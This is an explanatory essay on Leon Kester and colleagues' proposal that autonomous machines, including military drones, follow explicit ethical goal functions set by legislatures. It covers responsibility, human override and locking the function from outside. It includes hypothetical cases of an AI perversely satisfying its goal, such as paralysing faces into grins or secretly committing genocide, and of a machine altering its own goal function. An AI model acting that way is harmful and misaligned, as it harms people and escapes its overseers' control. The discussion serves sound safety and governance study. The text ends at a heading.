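# Leon Kester's proposal for ethical goal functions in autonomous systems

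## What is an ethical goal function?

An ethical goal function is a mathematical function that gives a number to each possible result of a machine's actions, according to how good a society judges that result to be. The machine uses these numbers to work out which action has the best expected result, and then takes it. Leon Kester, a researcher at the Dutch research organisation TNO, has argued since 2018, almost always with co-authors, that autonomous machines should have such a function. He has a doctorate in nuclear physics and has worked on the design of AI systems at TNO for about two decades. His recent work covers AI safety and governance.

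In a 2019 article for the Dutch military journal *Militaire Spectator*, Elands, Huizing and colleagues, a TNO group that includes Kester, object to the usual term "autonomous systems" because readers take it to mean machines that choose their own ethical goals. They prefer "intelligent systems", meaning systems that perform certain tasks by themselves, in certain settings and for a certain time, but accept control from particular people in defined roles.

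Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx (2018) argue in *Telling autonomous systems what to do* that nobody can write procedures for every failure and every situation a machine might meet, because the number of combinations of situations and actions explodes. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a street (is the light green, is the road wet, is there a cyclist on the left) already make more than a million different situations, and thirty make more than a billion, before counting the possible actions. Werkhoven and colleagues therefore want machines that can assess and manage themselves when something unexpected happens, and they want people to supply objectives that specify "the utility of every possible outcome". Utility is the economists' word for a number that measures how good a result is.

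Scoring every outcome is easier than writing a procedure for every situation, because a goal function is a formula and doesn't need to list the outcomes. Its designers choose which features matter and how much each one matters. The formula then gives a score to any outcome those features describe, including outcomes that nobody foresaw. The scores depend on the choice of features, so an outcome that is terrible in some way the formula doesn't measure can still get a good score.

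### Two routes to the same place

Elands and colleagues explain the idea with an automated vehicle that has to take a passenger from A to B. The passenger cares about travel time and comfort, and society cares about environmental impact and road safety. A goal function weights each of these goals and combines them into one number, which the vehicle uses to choose its route and driving style.

They give no figures, so the example below uses invented ones, and it leaves out comfort and the environment to keep the sums short. Each of two routes gets one mark between 0 and 1 for safety and another for speed. A route's score is its safety mark times the weight of safety, plus its speed mark times the weight of speed.

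| Route | Safety | Speed | Score with equal weights | Score with weights of 0.7 (safety) and 0.3 (speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

With equal weights, the vehicle takes route Y. With the heavier weight on safety, it takes route X. The switch happens when safety's share of the total weight passes 0.625. The planning software is the same in both cases, and only the two weights differ.

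Much of the appeal of a goal function is that it separates what a system should achieve from how it achieves it. Elands and colleagues point out that in conventional systems, the manufacturer's programmers often leave the objectives implicit in the problem-solving code, where they are hard to update once the machine is in use. A goal function takes the objectives out of that code. Aliman, Kester and colleagues named this separation in *Orthogonality-based disentanglement of responsibilities for ethical intelligent systems* (2019), and used it to assign the "what" and the "how" to different people.

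The choice of route depends on the state of the world as well as the weights. If a traffic jam cuts the speed mark of route Y from 0.9 to 0.5, its score under equal weights drops to 0.55 and the vehicle takes route X instead. Elands and colleagues contrast this with the military habit of fixing a desired end state in advance. Such a plan either reaches its end state or fails, whereas a goal function can still rank the options when the best result is unattainable.

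Weights also set the exchange rate between goals. With weights of 0.7 for safety and 0.3 for speed, a gain of about 0.23 in speed always makes up for a loss of 0.1 in safety, for every passenger. It is uncomfortable to see this rate written down, although human drivers make the same kind of trade, without having to state a rate, whenever they hurry.

An ethical goal function encodes ethical and legal values and is set by society or its representatives. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, add that the function should be cardinal, which means that the size of the differences between scores matters as well as their order. A plain ranking can show that a scratched bumper is better than a broken leg, but not how much better. A machine needs that information to weigh a small chance of a broken leg against a large chance of a scratched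 bumper.

According to Elands and colleagues, a good ethical goal function would have the machine take the decisions that qualified people would take in the same situation if they had enough time and the relevant information. This standard demands more careful judgement than anyone can exercise in the half-second before a collision.

### From scores to a decision

To use a goal function, an autonomous system must be able to predict the effects of its actions. Elands and colleagues describe a system that first uses its observations to estimate the present state of the world, including its own state. It then predicts how each possible course of action would change that state, scores the predicted changes with the goal function, and carries out the course of action with the best score. Gros, Kester and colleagues describe much the same procedure for road vehicles in *Modelling societal preferences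 for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (2025). The vehicle simulates the possible outcomes, computes the utility of each, selects a course of action, and adapts as new information comes in. They stress that the vehicle's values are set before it goes on the road, rather than at the moment of choice.

The function can only score what the rest of the system passes to it. For example, a heavy weight on safety will not protect a pedestrian the cameras have missed.

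Scoring an action is harder when its result is uncertain. Elands and colleagues mention a shot that has only a certain probability of hitting its target, and most actions on a road also have uncertain results. Each possible result has its own score, and the machine has to reduce these scores to a single number before it can compare one action with another. It can average the scores, weighting each by its probability, and economists call this average expected utility. Or it can score each action by its worst possible result and choose the action with the highest score.

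These two methods can disagree. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that overtaking a lorry has a 0.9 probability of leading to a result worth 0.9 and otherwise leads to a result worth 0.1, while staying behind the lorry gives 0.7 for certain. Overtaking is worth 0.82 on average (0.81 from the good result and 0.01 from the bad one), so a vehicle that goes by averages overtakes. A vehicle that goes by the worst case compares 0.1 with 0.7 and stays behind. It would stay behind even if the chance of the good result were 0.999, whereas the first vehicle would overtake whenever that chance was above 0.75.

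Elands and colleagues name both methods and leave the choice between them open. This choice blurs the division between the "what" and the "how", because the combining method determines how much risk of injury a car may impose on other people, even though it looks like a detail of the planning software. A society that set the weights but left the combining method to the manufacturer would also leave the manufacturer some of the ethical decisions.

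### Why not fixed rules?

The obvious alternative is to build the rules directly into the machine. In a military setting these would be the rules of engagement, the orders that specify when and how a force may fight. Elands and colleagues grant that this approach has strengths, since people can read the rules and it is generally clear when a system has broken one. But they repeat the 2018 objection that such a system needs a rule for every situation it can encounter. They add that rules can conflict, and that only a trade-off between the utilities of the actions can resolve such a conflict.

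TNO's description of its research programme, *Developing moral models for AI systems*, gives the example of a driver who pulls over illegally to let an ambulance pass. Capping a car's speed at the local limit contributes to road safety but does not help here. A programmer could add an exception for ambulances, then an exception to that exception for when the only free space is a pavement with people on it, and so on. TNO suggests instead giving the car a moral model, a specification of values in a format the car can interpret, from which it can calculate the right behaviour "in every imaginable situation". Kester claims less in his own papers. In *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, Aliman and Kester (2019) concede that a society can only approximate an ethical goal function, since nobody can ask people to score all possible future scenarios.

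Rules also let the people around a machine predict what it will do. A pedestrian knows what a red light means but has no way of knowing what a weighted sum will come to. Elands and colleagues partly accept this. They call it "an interesting option" to hard-code some rules as red lines and let the goal function work within them, though they admit that the machine would then sometimes reject the option with the highest score. In the route example, a ban on any route with a safety mark below 0.7 removes route Y, so a vehicle with equal weights takes route X and scores 0.65 instead of 0.75. They argue that people would trust such a system more and understand it faster. In the *Requisite Variety* paper, Aliman and Kester also treat legal rules and norms as possible constraints on the function.

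This seems to me the more plausible design, and it shrinks the dispute a good deal.

A few rules act as red lines that exclude some options, and the function chooses among the rest. These rules can still conflict, but they will do so less often than the rules in a full rulebook.

### Why not learn the values from people?

Most technical work on the problem instead has machines learn values from data. Aliman and Kester contrast their approach with three methods. In reinforcement learning, a machine tries different actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Reward modelling trains a separate model to supply that reward, typically from people's judgements of what the machine does. Inverse reinforcement learning infers people's goals from their behaviour.

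Kester's doubts about learning systems are partly technical. *Deep dive AI*, a set of presentation slides in Dutch (Kester, 2018), describes them as easy to apply and good at modelling complex problems quickly, but hard to understand, unpredictable and vulnerable to deception. Learning systems have become far more capable since then. The difficulty of understanding them matters most for ethical goal functions, because legislators cannot amend a value if nobody can find it in the system.

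Aliman and Kester also object that inferring values from observed choices only works if people already act in ways that maximise their own well-being. They argue that cognitive biases get in the way, so what people choose can differ from what they value when they experience it. A car that learned from ordinary traffic might learn to accept considerable danger to cyclists to save three minutes, a trade-off few drivers would defend if asked. In the *Requisite Variety* paper, Aliman and Kester add that neuroscientists and psychologists already know something about how moral judgement works, and that AI safety research could use this knowledge instead of having machines learn human intuitions in all their apparent complexity and ambiguity.

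Human bias is a reason not to copy people's behaviour, but a much weaker reason not to ask people to judge what a machine has done. Aliman and Kester also admit that people are bad at predicting how they will feel about future scenarios, so a function built from people's stated scores inherits some of the same distortion. When Gros and colleagues built an ethical goal function in 2025, they did learn values from human choices, because they estimated the function's weights from the choices people made in a survey.

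Aliman and Kester note that reward modelling makes a similar split between goals and problem-solving. Unlike a learned reward model, an explicit goal function is readable. Its features have names and its weights are written out as numbers, so the public can inspect them and a parliament can change them. *Moral programming* (Aliman and Kester, 2022) describes the aim as using human norms and values to steer AI "explicitly and traceably".

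In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, Liza Tennant, whose doctoral research is on moral reasoning in learning agents, describes the field as a spectrum from rules imposed from above to values inferred from human feedback or behaviour. Tennant argues that too few researchers work between these two ends. A function with named features and weights estimated from people's choices falls somewhere between them.

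Kester's position has also changed. *Moral programming* quotes the physicist David Deutsch's objection that decision-making is more than picking from existing options by a fixed formula, because people also invent new options. Aliman and Kester accept this and conclude that any moral model in a machine is a provisional approximation that people must keep updating. They also allow for other machine-readable formats, such as sets of rules. *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles* (2024), by Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues including Kester, goes further and lists goal functions as one of several methods, alongside set rules, predefined behaviour and learning from data that people have selected. Which method fits depends on the system and its setting. The paper still maintains that if a system must base its behaviour on moral values, its internal processes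 have to contain those values explicitly.

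## Who sets the goals, and who answers for what the machine does?

Aliman and Kester wrote the 2019 disentanglement paper with Peter Werkhoven of TNO and Utrecht University and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville. They picture two independent axes, one for how well a machine solves problems and one for the values it serves. They make manufacturers responsible for the first and the legislature, as the representative of society, responsible for the second. Their argument requires only one kind of machine whose goals and ability can vary independently, such as a planner that maximises a utility function. It therefore doesn't depend on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal.

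The four authors reach this arrangement partly by ruling out alternatives. They think a ban on advanced AI is unlikely. If governments left ethics to the market, each manufacturer would build in its own, and a court would struggle to decide whether the manufacturer, programmer, user or operator should answer for a harm.

Fixed rules would also mix up the responsibilities of legislators and programmers. Laws are written in ordinary language, which is ambiguous, so a programmer has to interpret a statute before encoding it, and in doing so makes decisions that belong to the legislature. When the law changes, every manufacturer has to revise its designs. Kester objects to learned reward models on similar grounds, because the user who trains the model sets the values without having been elected to do so.

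A goal function doesn't remove the work of interpretation, because somebody still has to turn "excessive civilian harm" into a number. In the 2019 paper this is the legislature's job, and the authors expect lawmakers to need either broad technical knowledge or help from researchers in AI and systems engineering. A member of parliament who can't follow the mathematics would have to trust those researchers. The arrangement is still an improvement, because the interpreters would work for parliament instead of the manufacturer and the public could inspect what they had written.

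By 2022 the division was less strict. In *Moral programming*, Aliman and Kester describe a large-scale system whose operator writes the moral model within legal limits. For small-scale uses, they let each user tailor a model. Having the operator write the model is easier to put into practice than having parliament write a function, but it means that an organisation with an interest in the result turns the law into numbers.

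### The military version

Elands, Huizing and colleagues give the fullest account of who does what. They start by describing military operations without goal functions. People lower down the chain of command often have to interpret the rules of engagement further, sometimes in a hurry. Software already does part of the work, such as estimating collateral damage, and its designers have decided which information matters. With so many people and programs involved, hardly anyone can understand each contribution to the result, and it is hard to hold anyone responsible for the whole. Ethicists call this the "many hands problem."

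Their scheme divides the work like this:

- The legislature writes the ethical goal function, which includes the laws of war and preferably applies to every type of operation.
- The government and the military authorities set the strategic goals and the rules of engagement for a particular mission.
- The commander turns these into a mission goal function, which must comply with the ethical one.
- The manufacturer tests the system before deployment, using mission functions and scenarios that the military authorities supply.
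- The courts decide who is accountable for unlawful acts.

Before the mission, the commander can ask the system how it would act in hypothetical situations. The system then explains its chosen course of action, and the commander approves or vetoes it. During the mission, the commander or an operator can abort it if the system performs far below expectations or malfunctions. Anyone who overrides a plan the machine derived from the goal functions must answer for doing so, possibly in court.

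As an exception, if a mission begins before an ethical goal function is available, the commander may write the ethical and legal part under time pressure, and the legislature can evaluate those choices. This exception would normally apply until a legislature has written a function.

The system itself must never change its goal function. A pure utility maximiser would avoid any action that it predicted would alter the function, because the change would lead to worse results as measured by the current function. But Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, points out that no predictive model is perfect, so such a machine could still alter its function by accident. Engineers would therefore have to lock the function from outside. Elands and colleagues suggest that blockchain technology might help to keep malicious people from tampering with it.

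### One unlawful strike

An invented case shows how the scheme assigns blame. A commander sends an armed drone to stop an ammunition convoy, which is passing a clinic. Striking now has a 0.95 probability of stopping the convoy and will kill six civilians. If the drone waits until the convoy reaches open road, the probability falls to 0.6 but no civilians will die. The mission goal function gives 10 points for stopping the convoy and deducts 2 points for each civilian death, as the ethical goal function requires. Waiting has an expected score of 6 and striking now has one of −2.5, so a drone that is working properly waits.

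Suppose that the drone strikes anyway, six people die, and a court finds the strike unlawful. The table gives four possible explanations.

| Fault | Points for the convoy | Deduction per death | Deaths predicted | Score for striking | Score for waiting | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the drone waits) | 10 | 2 | 6 | −2.5 | 6 | Nobody |
| Ethical goal function undervalues civilians | 10 | 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 6 | Legislature |
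| Mission goal function overvalues the convoy | 50 | 2 | 6 | 35.5 | 30 | Commander |
| Engineering fault leads to a bad prediction | 10 | 2 | 1 | 7.5 | 6 | Manufacturer |
| Commander overrides the plan to wait | 10 | 2 | 6 | −2.5 | 6 | Commander |

The override is the easiest to judge, because the records contain a plan to wait and an order to strike.

If the ethical goal function is at fault, everyone below the legislature has done their job. The courts in this scheme make sure all the other parties follow the function, so a court would need another standard to condemn the function itself, such as the laws of war that the legislature was supposed to encode. Even then, the likely remedy is to amend the function, and nobody is punished for the six deaths.

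The inflated mission weight shows a gap in the requirement that the commander's function "comply" with the legislature's. The commander in the table raised only the value of the convoy and left the deduction for a civilian death unchanged, but the drone strikes whenever the convoy's value is above about 34. A workable test of compliance would therefore have to limit the weight given to military gain relative to a civilian death, and Elands and colleagues don't supply such a test.

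The manufacturer also has a possible defence. It tested the drone on the scenarios it received, and if none of them had a clinic beside the road, it can put the blame back on the military authorities.

Hard-coded red lines would help here. A ban on strikes near medical buildings would have stopped the drone in the second and third rows of the table, however badly people had set the weights. It would also have stopped the drone with the bad prediction, provided the drone recognised the clinic. A court can check whether a machine broke such a ban without judging any weights. Dennis describes a similar earlier design, the "ethical governor" of Arkin and colleagues (2012), which can veto an autonomous weapon's targeting decisions using encoded laws of war and rules of engagement.

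### Was the value wrong, or the prediction?

In the table, a careless legislature and a faulty sensor lead to the same strike, and nobody on the ground could tell which had caused it. An investigator could tell from the drone's records, if they include both the predicted deaths and the deduction for each death, by putting in the correct figures and redoing the calculation. This is an advantage of an explicit function, since an investigator can't rerun a soldier's split-second decision from memory of it.

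Checking the drone's predictions is harder when they are probabilities. Suppose the drone estimated a 5% chance that the clinic was occupied, and there were people inside. One strike can't prove that the estimate was wrong. Investigators would need hundreds of similar predictions to check whether about one in twenty came true.

Some faults are hard to classify. The legislature may write a deduction for "civilians" into the goal function, but the manufacturer's software determines which figures on the camera count as civilians. If the software mistakes a farmer with a spade for a fighter, the legislature could blame the software, and the manufacturer could blame the definition.

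Elands and colleagues have the court rely on explanations from the commander, the manufacturer and the system as evidence. But the commander and the manufacturer may be defendants, and the manufacturer built the system. In the 2022 version of the scheme, Aliman and Kester have the system provide counterfactuals (accounts of what would have happened under other courses of action) that auditors and courts can use later. These records would be more credible if someone other than the manufacturer could verify them.

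The many hands problem arises again when several small faults add up. In the convoy example, waiting scores 6. If the legislature mistakenly halves the deduction per death, from 2 to 1, striking scores 3.5 and the drone still waits. The result is the same if the deduction is correct but the manufacturer's system predicts three deaths instead of six. With both errors, striking scores 6.5 and the drone strikes. The legislature and the manufacturer can each show that their own mistake would have been harmless by itself.

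The scheme gives each party involved a written task but doesn't reduce the number of parties. This makes an investigation easier, but it won't always identify a single culprit. In *Error-Correction for AI Safety* (2020), Aliman, Elands, Kester and colleagues draw on moral psychology to warn that people faced with serious harm and no clear culprit may wrongly believe the machine intended it.

### Does the commander still have control?

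Elands and colleagues expect their framework to allow public scrutiny of the ethical goal function and easier updates. They also expect it to put less moral pressure on commanders, because others would have settled the main dilemmas before the mission. Forces could also measure whether they were achieving their goals, instead of counting sorties flown or munitions dropped, as they often do now. The authors admit that these claims "remain to be validated through scientific research".

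Public scrutiny is limited because a country could publish its ethical goal function but would be very unlikely to publish the weights for a mission in progress. In the example, the fatal 50 points for the convoy are in the mission function, so outsiders would find the problem only afterwards, if a court or an inquiry released the file.

Lowering the moral pressure on commanders also has risks as well as benefits. Elands and colleagues worry that this pressure makes commanders over-cautious and their actions less effective, but some of that caution saves lives. A commander who feels that parliament has already made the decision may look less carefully at the clinic.

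The rule on overrides makes this worse. A commander who approves the machine's plan can cite the goal function as a defence, while one who vetoes it may have to justify the veto to a judge. If the drone predicts one death when its plan would kill six people, a commander who doubts the prediction has a few seconds to decide and probably can't prove that the machine is wrong. Approving the plan is still the safer choice for the commander's career.

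Still, there is a good reason for the rule. If commanders could override the function without answering for it, they could replace the legislature's values with their own whenever they liked, and they already have to answer for illegal force. But it seems wrong to examine vetoes more strictly than approvals. A fairer rule would examine both equally strictly, and would accept an honest doubt about the machine's prediction as a defence for holding fire. Courts would still have cases to judge, because holding fire isn't always the safe choice, for instance when the drone is protecting people from an attack.

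A veto also takes time. In *Moral programming*, Aliman and Kester acknowledge that people may take so long to understand a system's explanation that the damage is done before they can switch it off. They borrow an example from Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, who in 1960 imagined an automated factory that bankrupts its owner by making bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The commander of a drone has much less than six months to intervene.

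International law offers little help so far. "Meaningful human control" is a central term in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. A week-long conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules, and Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to start in 2026. The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Most of the treaty's members support a legally binding instrument, according to a count by the campaign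 group Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

The disentanglement paper expressed hope for an international consensus on publicly accessible goal functions, which might limit any AI race to competition over problem-solving ability. Countries have not yet agreed even to negotiate binding rules on these weapons, so they are a long way from publishing the values they program into the weapons.

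### Can trained models keep values and ability apart?

The 2019 design gives machine learning a limited role. Deep learning interprets the sensor data, and a separate planner chooses the action using an explicit model of the world and the legislature's goal function. Aliman, Kester and their co-authors thought learning alone could not produce good reactions to every situation in a reasonable time. They also advised against letting a system improve itself by learning once it is in use.

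Today's large language models don't follow this design. Training encodes a model's skills and its values in the same billions of numerical weights. OpenAI also writes the Model Spec that it trains its models to follow, and Anthropic does the same with its constitution for Claude. Each company therefore sets both the "what" and the "how" for its models, which is the arrangement that the disentanglement paper was meant to end.

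There are practical reasons for building systems this way. The blog essay *Orthogonality is expensive* compares planners, whose goals engineers can swap, with systems that learn directly which action to take. A planner has to work through the consequences of its options each time, and its world model has to hold information that might matter for some other goal. A system trained for one goal can skip most of this, so it needs far less computation to run, but what it has learned may work badly if someone changes the goal. According to the essay, full separation is one end of a trade-off between flexibility and computational efficiency, and there is no reason to expect it by default.

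Language models fall somewhere in between. One reader of the essay commented that these models can pursue any goal a person might plausibly have, because their training data contain so many human goals. A user can give a model a new goal in a sentence, but how faithfully the model pursues it, and what it refuses to do along the way, still depend on its training.

A legislature could take over writing the guiding document and leave the training to the company, which would restore part of the division of labour. But the document would be in ordinary language, and the company would have to interpret it to train on it. The 2019 paper raised the same objection to encoding statutes. A court could read the document but couldn't look up in the model's weights how much a civilian death counts.

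Using a trained model only to predict outcomes and an explicit function to score them would be closer to the original plan. In *Moral programming*, Aliman and Kester count deep-learning systems among those that allow this separation. That is plausible for a learned predictor inside a planner, but much less so for a language model that chooses its own actions.

### Control or shared values

In *Error-Correction for AI Safety*, Aliman, Elands and colleagues describe a more basic limit, the "AI safety paradox". Control over an AI system trades off against real agreement with it on values, and they metaphorically call the two conjugate requirements. People can control a system that doesn't understand morality, for example with an ethical goal function, but it will understand too little to model human morality properly. A system that could consciously create and understand explanations, as people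 do, might come to share human values and even help to develop new ones. But its behaviour would depend on ideas it hadn't yet had, which nobody can predict.

The authors classed all AI systems of 2020 as controllable. AI systems have since become much better at producing explanations, but people dispute whether any of them understands an explanation in the conscious sense that the paradox requires. If one ever does, the 2019 division of responsibilities will no longer fit it. The authors expect that such a system would deserve rights similar to human rights, and that people could no more control it with a goal function than they can control one another.

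## How could a society write its ethics as a function?

A machine can satisfy the literal wording of a goal in a way that the people who set the goal would reject. AI safety researchers call this perverse instantiation. In an example by Bostrom, people ask a machine to make them smile, and it paralyses their faces into permanent grins. In one by Yampolskiy, they ask it to make all people happy, and it kills everyone, since that leaves nobody unhappy.

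In *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, Aliman and Kester blame such disasters on two faults. One is a badly chosen goal, since smiling is a poor measure of how well a person's life is going. They suggest a broader psychological measure of well-being, such as PERMA, which covers positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. A population with paralysed faces would score badly on most of these.

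But a better measure can still go wrong. Aliman and Kester imagine a machine whose goal is to make all people flourish. It carries out a secret genocide until the few people left, who know nothing about it, all flourish. These survivors would score well on PERMA. The function measures only how future people will feel, and leaves out how the people who wrote it feel about the killing. Aliman and Kester call this the "perspectival fallacy of utility assignment". The people who wrote the function score the future as if they were detached observers, but then judge the result perverse from their own point of view.

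### Scoring the whole transition

A classical utilitarian function has the form U(s′), where s′ is the state of the world after an action. If a genocide and a gentle fall in birth rates end in the same small, flourishing population, the function must give them the same score.

Aliman and Kester's remedy, augmented utilitarianism, instead uses U_x(s, a, s′), where s is the starting state, a is the action, s′ is the resulting state, and x is the person judging. Because x scores the whole transition, the genocide can get a terrible score even though it ends in the same state as the fall in birth rates.

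A utilitarian could reply that the description of a result should include its history. That would also deal with the genocide, but only if the designers remembered to include the history. Reinforcement learning engineers already use some rewards that depend only on the result and others that depend on the whole transition. In the *Requisite Variety* paper, Aliman and Kester argue that designers of ethical functions for critical uses must score the whole transition, because scoring results alone is unsafe.

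They support this with dyadic morality, a psychological theory by Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray. According to the theory, people find an act more immoral the more they see it as an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable victim. Their judgement therefore depends on the agent, the act and the victim, and varies between observers. Virtue ethics concentrates on the agent, deontology on the action and utilitarianism on the consequences, whereas augmented utilitarianism can take all three into account.

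The paper's title comes from a law of cybernetics, which holds that a system's responses must be at least as varied as the problems it faces. If people's moral judgements depend on something the function leaves out, an attacker can construct a situation that the function scores as acceptable but most people find appalling. For example, a function that counted injuries but ignored consent would give the same score to an operation and a stabbing that left the same wound.

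By 2022, in *Moral programming*, Aliman and Kester had settled on four basic elements: the perceiver, the agent, the action and the patient (whoever is acted upon). A moral model can specify any of these or leave it blank. To show that the perceiver matters, they cite a finding that people rated crashes of self-driving cars as more severe than similar crashes of human-driven cars, whatever the cause. A function that counted only injuries would miss this difference. But it isn't clear that a society should include it, because a car that acted on such a judgement might hand control back to a human who drives worse.

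### Is the framework really non-normative?

Aliman and Kester call augmented utilitarianism non-normative because it doesn't tell people what they ought to do. It is meant to identify what a society "should want" a machine to do if that society wants to maximise expected utility. This "should" is conditional, as when a mechanic says that drivers who want their engine to last should change the oil. Society chooses the goal, and Aliman and Kester only suggest well-being. The 2022 chapter describes the framework as an empty scaffold for others to fill in.

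That description fits the blank function, but filling it in involves many value judgements. Aliman and Kester want to correct biases in people's scores, which requires a standard for a good score. They also hope the process will bring "ethical enhancement", so they need some idea of what counts as better. Their method of adding up scores gives each person the same total weight, which is a democratic principle. These commitments are reasonable, but a society would have to argue for them like any others.

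If the framework were purely descriptive, it would also describe people's prejudices. If a society despised a minority, its scores would reflect that contempt and so would the function, since nothing in U_x(s, a, s′) would prevent it. Legal constraints on the function could prevent it, but only if the same society had passed decent laws.

### Adding up the scores

In the full theory, each person's score for a transition depends on their mental state, which depends in turn on their body, their surroundings and their past experience. Nobody could collect such scores for every possible transition. The *Requisite Variety* paper therefore proposes an approximation for one domain at a time, such as road traffic:

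U_total(s, a, s′) = Σₙ Σᵢ wᵢⁿ fᵢⁿ(Cᵢ)

- Cᵢ is a cluster of related measurements, such as the speed of a collision and the severity of the injuries. Unrelated measurements get separate clusters.
- fᵢⁿ is the function that person n uses to turn those measurements into a score. It may be a straight line, or a curve on which the first improvements in safety count for more than later ones.
- wᵢⁿ is the weight that person n gives to cluster i. Each person's weights sum to 1.
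- The inner sum gives one person's score for the transition, and the outer sum adds the scores of everyone taking part.

Aliman and Kester compare this to a vote that each person can divide among the clusters. People can disagree on the weights as long as they agree on the list of measurements, the method of adding up, and a way to check whether the finished function works.

Suppose three people must choose between two driving styles. Style A scores 0.9 on safety and 0.2 on speed, and style B scores 0.6 on safety and 0.8 on speed. All the figures are invented, and all three people use these scores unchanged.

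| Person | Weight on safety | Weight on speed | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Bram | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Carla | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Total | | | 1.86 | 2.04 |

B wins even though Anna and Bram both prefer A, because Carla prefers B by 0.33 while Anna and Bram together prefer A by only 0.15. A defender of the formula could say that a minority that cares a great deal should be able to outweigh a majority that hardly minds.

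Carla can manipulate the formula because it relies on her own report of how much she cares. Suppose her honest weight on safety is 0.5. Her scores would then be 0.55 for A and 0.70 for B, and the totals would tie at 2.00. By claiming 0.3, she makes B win. Anna and Bram can exaggerate too. If they put all their weight on safety and Carla puts all hers on speed, the totals tie at 2.00 again, and the function no longer reflects how much each of them cares.

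Society could use the median weight instead of the sum. In the example, the median weight on safety is 0.7, so A wins, and Carla gains nothing by lowering her stated weight from 0.5 to 0.3. But a median doesn't reflect how strongly the minority feels, and with three or more clusters the medians may not sum to 1. Estimating weights from people's choices in a survey, as Gros and colleagues did, makes exaggeration harder, though a determined respondent could still exaggerate.

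The formula also doesn't set a scale for the individual scoring functions. If Carla's function could go up to 10 and Anna's only up to 1, Carla would have about ten times the influence, even though each person's weights summed to 1. Everyone would need to use the same scale.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that utility functions neglect the possibility that human values are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure. For example, Bram may believe that no gain in speed can justify any extra danger to a child. With simple weights like those in the table, he can only express this by giving speed a weight of zero, but he does care about speed when no child is near, so a red line would suit him better.

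The approximation also weakens the protection against perverse instantiation. If every measurement on the agreed list describes the end state, the formula is still U(s′), although more people are involved. It would account for the secret genocide only if somebody had thought to include the killing on the list.

### How would anyone know that the function was right?

Aliman and Kester propose testing a function before use by letting people experience simulated futures through films, audio stories or virtual reality. Researchers would measure how pleasant or unpleasant each person feels from moment to moment, add this up over the simulation, and then add up the results for everyone. This is meant to reflect how people would experience an outcome more closely than a questionnaire can, since people are bad at predicting their own feelings.

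Taken literally, this formula favours long films. Ten minutes of mild pleasure at 0.2 a minute score 2.0, while two minutes of strong pleasure at 0.8 a minute score only 1.6. Researchers could easily make the films the same length. It is harder to separate how people feel about an event from how they judge it. A film of a necessary amputation is horrible to watch, and a film of a comforting lie may be pleasant.

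After deployment, society would compare the results with a measure it had agreed on in advance, such as people's well-being or their satisfaction with the system. It would then revise the function at regular intervals, much as it holds regular elections. Representative experts, for example from the legislature, could draft the function instead of consulting everyone. Their draft is meant to approximate the function the whole population would have produced, but nobody could check whether it does without consulting at least a sample of that population.

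Regular revision assumes that public opinion is a fair test of the system. Kanwal and Tran, in *Constructive Alignment*, object that people's preferences change through interaction, particularly with adaptive technology. After five years in cars that favour speed, passengers may come to accept more danger, and the next revision would record their new tolerance as society's view. Aliman and Kester even hope for some influence of this kind. They suggest that if machines raised everyone's well-being, people's experiences would become more alike and their moral judgements might converge. Such agreement would make a function easier to write without showing that the function had been right.

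### The feedback loop

In *Transformative AI Governance and AI-Empowered Ethical Enhancement Through Preemptive Simulations*, Aliman and Kester had already called this cycle of use and revision a "socio-technological feedback-loop". *Moral programming* defends it on the philosophical ground that any moral model could be wrong. Aliman and Kester follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who pointed out that no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white. Nobody can prove a moral model right either, so a society may as well start with a reasonable, well-tried one and design the machine for updates. People can also test rival functions against each other in simulations to find their faults.

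The 2022 version has an outer loop that connects the legislature, the operator, the machine and its surroundings, and an inner loop between the operator and the machine. Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven (2023), in *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*, turned these into four nested loops, called governance, design, configuration and operation. A team that includes lawyers, legislators, ethicists, soldiers, engineers and campaign groups assesses the risk of unintended harm. It writes down the goals and values, decides whether the system needs a mathematical model of harm, and tests the result before use. The authors describe the method as "still heavily under research" and note that no established body checks whether such a team represents everyone it should.

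In 2024, Heijnen and colleagues replaced the configuration loop with a development loop and made configuration part of operation. Their example is remotely activated guns that protect a military base from car bombs. In the governance loop, officials review the weapon under existing law. The design loop specifies how guards and guns should work together, the development loop builds and tests the system, and the operation loop covers its use. The outer loops run more slowly than the inner ones, and each can change the others. If the guns hit a bystander, the army might retrain the guards, redesign the system or reconsider the rules.

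This version is more realistic than one in which a parliament writes a function and waits for the next vote. It also shows how many people can change the values before they reach the machine. When a design is vague, a programmer may end up deciding how a moral value affects the machine's behaviour, and Heijnen and colleagues want methods that prevent this. They acknowledge that people find it hard to put their values into words, because moral judgements are often emotional and implicit. Choosing the participants is also difficult, especially when they ought to include citizens of the area where the army is operating.

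No loop can revise a function during an attack. Elands and colleagues describe a commander who is defending a compound against armed drones as refugees approach it, when new threats appear. They say a person must take over if the function and the machine's model of the world don't cover the new situation. But they also recommend setting the values in advance for attacks too fast or too large for people to handle, when taking over is hardest.

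### Should a machine have a utility function at all?

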